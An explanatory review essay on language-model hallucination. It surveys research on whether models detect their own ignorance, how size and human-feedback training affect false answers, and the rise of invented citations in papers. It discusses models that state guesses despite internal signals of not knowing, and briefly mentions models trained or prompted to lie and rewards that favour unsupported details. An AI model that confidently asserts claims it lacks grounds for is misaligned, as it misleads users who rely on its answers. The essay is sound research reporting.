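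These repairs can still reduce hallucination. Real text contains errors that a model can copy, on top of the errors the theorem predicts, and a system that looks up a missing date no longer has to guess it. But the remaining cause is the objective, as the alignment view holds. Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for resembling its source text even when the model lacks the facts behind it. Kalai and Vempala observe that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. Their proof does not involve any intent to mislead. The 2025 paper adds that common tests reward guessing, which helps explain why models still hallucinate after later training.

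The invented dates are therefore an alignment failure in the weak sense. Whether they are also one in the strong sense depends on whether the model can detect that it lacks a date, and the theorem applies either way. The memorise-and-guess model records exactly which questions its training text answered, so it could abstain on all the others. It gives dates anyway because the text it imitates usually does. If a user wanted a date only when the model had one, this model would meet both conditions of the Codex paper's test for misalignment. A base model with no such record would invent the same dates by ordinary error.

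## Do models know when they are making something up?

An invented date is an alignment failure in the strong sense only if the model has the true date or a usable signal that it lacks the date. The output alone doesn't show whether it has either, so researchers have asked models to assess their own answers, examined the models' internal activity, and altered that activity to see whether the answers change.

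### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model answered a question, then read its answer back and chose between "true" and "false". P(True) is the probability it gave to "true". With 20 solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was fairly well calibrated, but without examples it usually stayed close to 50 percent. Larger models did better on almost every task. Answers that the largest model rated above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

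However, judging an answer may be easier than producing one. A model that has written "James Monroe" as the third US president can check that name against what it has stored about Monroe. To answer correctly, it would have had to recall Jefferson from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models are better at verifying answers than generating them. P(True) is therefore good evidence that a model can catch some of its errors on a second look, but weaker evidence that it had the information when it first answered.

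A second experiment avoided this problem by having the model predict its success before it answered. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were right, a prediction they call P(IK), for "I know". That share is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

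The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it could answer from questions it couldn't. The score is the chance that a random question it could answer got a higher P(IK) than a random question it couldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
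| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained model transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to stories, where it almost always predicted a low chance of success. Larger models transferred better. The predictions also changed sensibly with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18 percent, which rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

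P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what a particular model has stored. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Some of the signal is specific to the model, but the gap of about 0.06 is small.

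This distinction has only a limited effect on the Codex paper's test of misalignment, because a model that can only estimate a question's difficulty can still use the estimate to abstain on hard questions. But the estimate will be wrong for some questions, and an invented answer in those cases may be an ordinary error rather than misalignment.

### Reading truth from internal activity

Unlike training a model to predict P(IK), probing looks for the signal in the model's internal activity without changing the model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave models 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a probe on the activity produced by statements about five topics, then tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the topic. Using the best layer, its average accuracy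 was 71 percent for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B. When OPT was given a few solved examples and prompted to judge the statements, its accuracy was 54 percent.

Those statements came from the researchers, so a more relevant test used 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, about half of them true. The best accuracy on these was 64 percent, or 71 percent after the researchers used some of the sentences to adjust the cut-off between true and false. Before the adjustment, the probe classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted anything plausible, which would be a serious weakness in a hallucination detector. But GPT-4 judged 84 percent of the same sentences correctly, so OPT may also have lacked many of the facts.

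A signal that a statement is false can also come too late for the model to finish the sentence correctly. Azaria and Mitchell give an example that places the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of Niger". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct ending was possible after "the republic of".

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how the signal changes as a model writes. It was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the response began, and peaked at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives TriviaQA results for two instruction-tuned models, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

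| Method of detecting errors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score the model gave any answer token | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The result at the end of the question matters most for abstention, because the model has not yet written anything. Its internal activity at that point gives some indication of whether it will be right, but a far from reliable one. The higher scores at the answer tokens are consistent with the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

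Orgad and colleagues also found cases where a probe could pick out the correct answer to a question that the model consistently answered wrongly. *Inside-Out* (2025) examines this more systematically. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal activity ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any measure based on its outputs. In three models, the internal measure was better by a relative average of 40 percent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. Some correct answers ranked first internally but never appeared even in extensive sampling. A model like this has some information about the right answer, but it is less clear that the model can use it.

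### What do the probes measure?

A probe learns whatever best separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data, and this may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation completely would score about 18 percent, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

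They then tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It pairs each statement *x⁺* with its negation *x⁻* and trains a probe *p* to minimise

$$\bigl(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\bigr)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for being undecided. But a probe can reach a loss of only 0.0009 without learning anything about truth, by giving 0.97 to every sentence without a negation and 0.03 to every sentence with one. Most of the trained probes did almost exactly this, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

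Better training data could fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed or easy to look up. A probe could therefore do well in tests by detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. Such a probe would classify GPT-3's claim about the smashed mirror as true.

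Even an accurate probe may not reveal anything the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate, but they are not what the uncle believes. Following the philosopher Harding, they say that to count as representing truth, an internal pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it in its task, and it must be capable of being wrong. They don't conclude that models lack beliefs, and they think experiments can investigate the question.

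Later work supports the warning about new data. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes were no better than simple measures of the model's confidence. *Did You Lie?* reports that every detector based on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in existing probes and propose a probe with more than two classes, since a model may have no information about whether a statement is true. Cheang and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether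 its output is true. If so, a probe may miss a false answer that the model recalls in the same way as a true one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the output changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many simpler components. Some components indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film as one it could recall facts about. Altering these components changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The components that indicated an unfamiliar name also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a person or thing forward to the answer.

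Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, before any chat training, and suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This would explain why Gekhman's model could generalise from "I don't know" labels to new questions after modest fine-tuning. If a base model detects that a name is unfamiliar and gives a birth date anyway, the answer is an alignment failure in the strong sense, as it is for the memorise-and-guess model.

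*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline questions about people by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates components that suppress this default, while an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves it in place. When the researchers activated these components for a question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

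The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name, which switched off the refusal, but lacked the information to answer correctly. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, who is also a published researcher, may be errors of this kind. They are harder to classify than an invented date for a stranger, because a signal that the name is familiar does not indicate whether the model has the date. These explanations come from a few traced examples, so they do not show how common the failure is.

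Interventions can also bring out a fact that the model has but fails to give. The steering experiments in *HACK* corrected only a minority of such errors. Most of the information that a probe or a second prompt can find is evidently hard to use.

### Errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two kinds of error by behaviour. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They counted a model as having the fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if none were, and they excluded questions with one to five right answers. They then repeated the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, with different text in front. The table gives the range of error rates across the models.

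| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request in the voice of an invented character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers to other questions | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal when instructed to be factual, although it had previously answered "polar bear". Wrong answers in the prompt caused the most errors, as one would expect from snowballing. These percentages are shares of the questions the models could answer, not of all their hallucinations.

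Adding another instruction to be factual, "regardless of any issues in the text", corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but only 1 to 3 percent of those they made when they didn't know it. Simhi and colleagues report that other wordings worked as well. Some of the gain may therefore come from simply changing the prompt, since the models had answered the questions in the first group correctly under a different prompt. The contrast is still good evidence that the two groups differ, and probes could also distinguish them to some extent. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between errors that an equivalent wording corrects and errors that recur under every wording.

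Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated the shares for much stronger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. If *c_q* of the answers to question *q* are right and *i_q* are wrong, the model's grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the article's text up to the answer. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on each of four questions asked without the article. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the answer to two of the questions is the club, and the answer to the other two is the band.

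GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Models like these failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent when they reasoned first. Over 70 percent of GPT-5.2's remaining failures involved facts it had encoded. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3 percent of those, compared with 84.6 percent for the most-visited pages.

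The definitions favour this result because success on a single task is enough to count a fact as encoded, while a model that answers three of the four questions perfectly and gets half its answers to the fourth wrong doesn't "know" the fact. The article's text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model infer the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller cue, the first token of the answer. As a control, it supplies wrong first tokens that are about equally probable and begin the same type of answer.

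A third estimate comes from questions that combine two facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists, where one fact ruled out the wrong candidate and another fitted the right one. In one configuration, Claude got both facts right when asked about them separately for 76.3 percent of the questions, but it still hallucinated on 19.0 percent of those questions. These hallucinations made up 60.7 percent of its errors. Missing knowledge still made errors more likely, since the figures imply an error rate of about 40 percent when Claude missed at least one fact. But cases where a model missed both facts accounted for at most 5.5 percent of errors.

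These shares depend heavily on the questions. Facts from Wikipedia are relatively prominent, and the two-fact questions let models combine known facts wrongly. In Sadi's experiment with SimpleQA questions, the models could hardly ever give the right answer when asked afresh. That is a reason not to apply the 70 percent figure to every invented birthday, though it doesn't prove that the facts were absent from the weights.

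When a model has encoded a fact but fails to recall it, the first condition of the Codex test may hold, because a different prompt can bring the fact out. In Calderon's experiment, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the reasoning models could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning takes more computation, so ideally a model would use it only when needed. To do that, the model must detect when its first answer is likely to be wrong, which Calderon and colleagues treat as a separate ability that models still have to develop.

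## Did larger models hallucinate less, as each view implied?

GPT-2 Large, the 2019 model that Holtzman and colleagues used to study decoding, had 762 million parameters. Elon Musk said that Grok 4, a 2025 model from his company xAI, has 3 trillion, as reported by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models. Both views of hallucination implied that this growth should have reduced it.

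### Predictions about scale

The defect view's predictions about model size mostly have to be inferred from its mechanisms. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should have learned more facts and make fewer first mistakes for exposure bias to build on. Size should help less with mismatched references, because a model that fits them perfectly still adds unsupported details. A larger model would do better only if it had learned the correct details to add. Learning more facts could even do harm when the model is given a source text. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models more often answered from memory when a passage contradicted what they had memorized.

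Alignment researchers made more explicit predictions about scale. Gao expected even superhuman models to assert things they did not know if developers trained them by imitation, and Ortega and colleagues expected self-delusion to persist no matter how powerful the model was. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) expected larger models to produce more "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are probable in the training text, such as GPT-3's claim about the smashed mirror.

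Suppose that 60 percent of web pages about dropping a penny from the Empire State Building contain the claim that it would kill a pedestrian. A small model that has learned little about the subject might assign this claim a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over bland continuations. A model that fits the pages perfectly assigns it 0.6, and with greedy decoding it outputs the myth every time.

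### The TruthfulQA results

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions designed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that models learn from human text. The questions covered 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. One question was about a dropped penny. The two smallest versions of GPT-3 answered that it would fall to the ground, the next size up answered that it had no comment, and the largest gave the false answer "You would be killed."

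An answer counted as truthful if it made no false claims. Even "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives the results for GPT-3 with greedy decoding.

| Version of GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
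| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The 58 percent in the last row was the best result of any model tested. A person scored 94 percent, and 87 percent of that person's answers were both true and informative. But the person answered only 250 of the questions and had internet access, while the models answered from memory.

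The largest models were generally the least truthful, as predicted. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest. Much of the small models' truthfulness came from answers that said little, and the largest model was less truthful partly because it said more. The GPT-Neo/J models, which resemble GPT-3 but come from another group, followed the same pattern. From 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of true answers fell from 43.6 to 26.8 percent, while the share that were both true and informative rose from 10.3 to 18.2 percent.

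A multiple-choice version of the test avoids this difficulty, because a model cannot do well on it by being vague. Larger models did worse on this version too, which supports the idea that they had learned the misconceptions better. However, all the models scored poorly, and none did significantly better than random guessing.

The prompt is also relevant to the strong sense of alignment failure, because it cut the share of false answers from about 80 to 42 percent without changing any weights. GPT-3 could evidently withhold many of the falsehoods it stated by default. It did this mostly by giving less informative answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points.

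### How the choice of questions affected the trend

Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering necessarily lowered the largest model's score and lowered the smaller models' scores less, so it alone could have made scores fall as model size increased.

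The filtering exaggerated the downward trend in GPT-3 but did not create it. On a truth scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's score fell from 0.33 at its smallest size to 0.21 at its largest on the full test, and from 0.38 to 0.28 on the unfiltered questions. The 175-billion-parameter version did slightly better on those questions than the 6.7-billion one. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 on them.

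Another possibility is that the wording of the questions confused large models for reasons unrelated to human misconceptions. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models were more truthful on these control questions in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. These results make odd wording an unlikely explanation, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions.

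### What happened in later models

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report multiple-choice results from three newer model families, in which the trend reversed and scores rose again at the largest sizes. Each family differed from GPT-3 in more than size. DeepMind filtered the pretraining data for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, more heavily for high-quality and scientific text. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic trained its models to respond as if they had been given a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers.

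The Anthropic result is the most informative because it includes scores for the models without that extra step, which showed the original downward trend. This supports the prediction about size when the training objective stays the same. But developers rarely changed size alone, so the prediction was a poor guide to the products that followed. Gopher's improvement fits the defect view better, because cleaner pretraining text contains fewer myths to imitate, though nobody separated the effect of its data from that of its size.

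Scores improved slowly with model size. If the straight-line trend through the three InstructGPT results held, a model would need 10²⁰ parameters to score 48 percent, compared with 95 percent for a person. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress and warned against relying on only three points.

### Rare facts

Most invented birthdays are not popular misconceptions, so TruthfulQA is a poor test of them. Kandpal and colleagues studied this kind of ignorance in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Models answered trivia questions more accurately when the pretraining data contained more documents related to the question. Larger models were better at learning rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few supporting documents. When models were given relevant documents with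 the question, their accuracy depended less on how often the fact had appeared in training.

Increasing a model's size therefore reduces hallucination only about facts that the training text contains, so Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on hallucination applies equally to a larger calibrated model trained on the same text.

Larger base models made fewer entity errors when Lee and colleagues had them write about topics from Wikipedia, but they invented more facts when Ivgi and colleagues asked for more than exist.

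Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that storing rare facts was a smaller problem for recent models than Kandpal's estimate implied, at least for facts on Wikipedia, although recalling them remained difficult.

### Accuracy and guessing in late 2026

A model can make fewer false statements either by learning more facts or by abstaining when it lacks one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues used leading models' answers to make sure the questions were hard. The models have no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

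Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

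A hallucination rate of 81 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 81 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 81 percent of its answers were false. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, we multiply the rate by one minus the accuracy. For GPT-5, with an accuracy of 39 percent, this is 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49 percent.

The test's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Figures marked "about" in the table are not stated in the sources and are calculated from these relationships. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for the last two models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard.

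| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting (2025) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | about 53% | about 85% | about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
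| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The 2026 models answered a revised set of questions. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the leaderboard, most models score lower on the new set, so the revision probably does not explain the rise in accuracy. Public questions can leak into training data, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

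Accuracy improved, as the prediction about ignorance implied. The best score rose from 39 percent in the 2025 paper to 57 percent for GPT-5.5 on a later leaderboard and 68 percent for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's size might explain its lead in 2025. But most leading developers do not publish parameter counts, and they changed their data and training methods, so we can't attribute the improvement to size alone.

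The tendency to answer without the right information followed no such pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, knew far less than GPT-5 but made fewer than half as many false statements, because it abstained more. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions as Haiku, but for a different reason. It answered most questions correctly and usually gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues also found that general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a combined measure of ability but guessed often.

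A low hallucination rate requires neither a large model nor much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on an earlier 2026 leaderboard. Judging by its name, it has about a billion parameters, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's size. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an overall score of zero, and that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

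A high rate isn't always a sign of overconfidence either. Under the test's scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half. Suppose a model is 75 percent sure of each of 100 answers and gets 75 right. It scores 75 − 25 = 50, and its confidence is accurate, but its hallucination rate is 100 percent because it never abstained. About three quarters of Fable 5.1's answers were right, excluding partially correct ones, so many of its errors may be reasonable guesses. That explanation fits GPT-5 less well, because it gave more wrong answers than right ones and would have scored higher by declining every question.

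Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can combine broad knowledge with frequent abstention. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4 percent, but its overall score is outside the top three, which implies an accuracy below 50 percent. Gao predicted that imitation would not teach models of any size to abstain. These results do not contradict that prediction, because all of these models had training beyond imitation. They are also consistent with it, because greater knowledge did not by itself bring abstention.

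### Which weaknesses disappeared

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compares newer and older models from the same families on a behavioural measure of epistemic honesty. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, by 0.052 on average. The largest gain, 0.093, was for GPT-5.4-mini over GPT-4o-mini. Four pairs are too few for statistical significance, because all four differences would point the same way by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The study was meant to cover eight pairs, but some models were no longer available or did not suit the method.

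In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had strengthened.

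High rates of invented references were among the earlier findings that no longer held. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55 percent of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any. Turner's commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the rate in the leading models as at or near zero. Errors in counting letters, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, had also largely disappeared.

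Hallucinations about specialised subjects and the invention of nonexistent software packages had only weakened. This difference roughly fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues. Their bound covers facts that appear only once in the training data, as details of a specialised subject may, but not spelling or frequently cited titles. However, Queen and Zou measured change by release date, so their results combine the effects of size, data, training and reasoning. An expired finding may also still hold for some individual models.

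### Invented references in published papers

Invented references became more common in the scientific literature even as newer models produced fewer of them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large publication databases, used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

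Some real references also fail such a search, for example because of formatting errors. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above the stable level it held before language models came into wide use, rather than labelling individual references as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

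The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may reflect the arrival of search and research assistants that add citations automatically. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. Most affected papers had only a few, which suggests many authors accepted references from a model without checking each one.

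Topaz and colleagues found the same trend by a different measure, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). They found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

These figures measure how people use models, not how often the models hallucinate. The number of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from a model, how many of those are invented, and how many of the invented ones the authors catch. If 2 percent of all references come from unchecked model output and 20 percent of those are invented, then 0.4 percent of all references are invented. If models improve until only 5 percent of the references they produce are invented, but authors take 8 percent of all references from them unchecked, the share in print is still 0.4 percent.

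## Did training on human feedback reduce hallucination?

Nearly all of today's chatbots have been trained on human feedback, and the two views of hallucination implied different effects from this training. If exposure bias is the main cause, any training on a model's own output should help, because the model learns to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Minimum risk training, which trains translation models on their own output, removed about a fifth of hallucinations. If the main cause is that imitation teaches a model to make claims it has no information to support, the reward must also penalise false claims but not abstentions.

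In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), Gao expected reinforcement learning to favour calibration, but warned that a model may find unintended ways to score well on a flawed reward. Most chatbots combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Gao thought this combination could have the problems of either method, both, or neither, depending on how far the reinforcement learning moves the model.

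### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, was an early large test. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to check outputs for tasks that supply a source text, such as summarising an article, and to mark any that added information missing from the source. GPT-3 added such information in 41 percent of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21 percent.

OpenAI's web page announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also gives results for the stage in between. Its figures combine three model sizes.

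| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination with a source text (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The figure for RLHF is 17 percent on the page and 21 percent in the paper. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the researchers trained two RLHF versions, one of which also continued training on pretraining text. They call that version InstructGPT, and the page may report the figure for the other.

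When models were given a source text, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the unsupported additions, but RLHF brought some back. Exposure bias predicts the opposite, because RLHF trains a model on its own output and supervised fine-tuning does not. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference, while RLHF nearly doubled the score.

The order differs partly because the person who writes a demonstration summary has the same article as the model. Gao's argument about imitation applies when the writer knows something the model doesn't, and here the writer has little to add. Imitating these demonstrations therefore teaches a model to stay within the source. About 27 percent of the fine-tuning examples were tasks of this kind. The contractors' demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens, and a short output has less room for additions.

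The other reason is how TruthfulQA counts uninformative answers. The table below gives Ouyang's automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. For the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, told to abstain if unsure |
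|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from 28 to 52 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that gave no information. The score of 0.206 in OpenAI's table is probably the share of answers that were both true and informative, since every model in the paper that had only supervised fine-tuning scored above 0.32 on truth alone. Saying less doesn't improve a model's score on that measure, whereas leaving an unsupported detail out of a summary counts as a success.

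The extra instruction raised the fine-tuned model's share of true answers to 85 percent, so the model could evidently withhold false answers. The same instruction made the last model in the table less truthful, for no obvious reason. Specially trained models assigned all these scores. Human judges found smaller but still significant improvements from RLHF, and rated the smallest InstructGPT slightly below a GPT-3 of the same size.

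The fall from 41 percent also overstates how much training reduced GPT-3's tendency to make things up. GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. When someone asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more instructions for stories. Off-task text will usually contain something the source does not support. Ouyang and colleagues also say the test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for InstructGPT.

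OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to quote the pages behind its answers, so that raters could compare a claim with its source. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On TruthfulQA, 75 percent of its answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative. The experiment changed the model's access to information as well as the feedback, so these results do not measure the effect of feedback alone.

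### What the raters rewarded

During training, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation because the researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. A summary with a useful but unsupported detail could therefore be preferred in training but counted as a hallucination in the evaluation. This may be why RLHF brought back some unsupported additions, although Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

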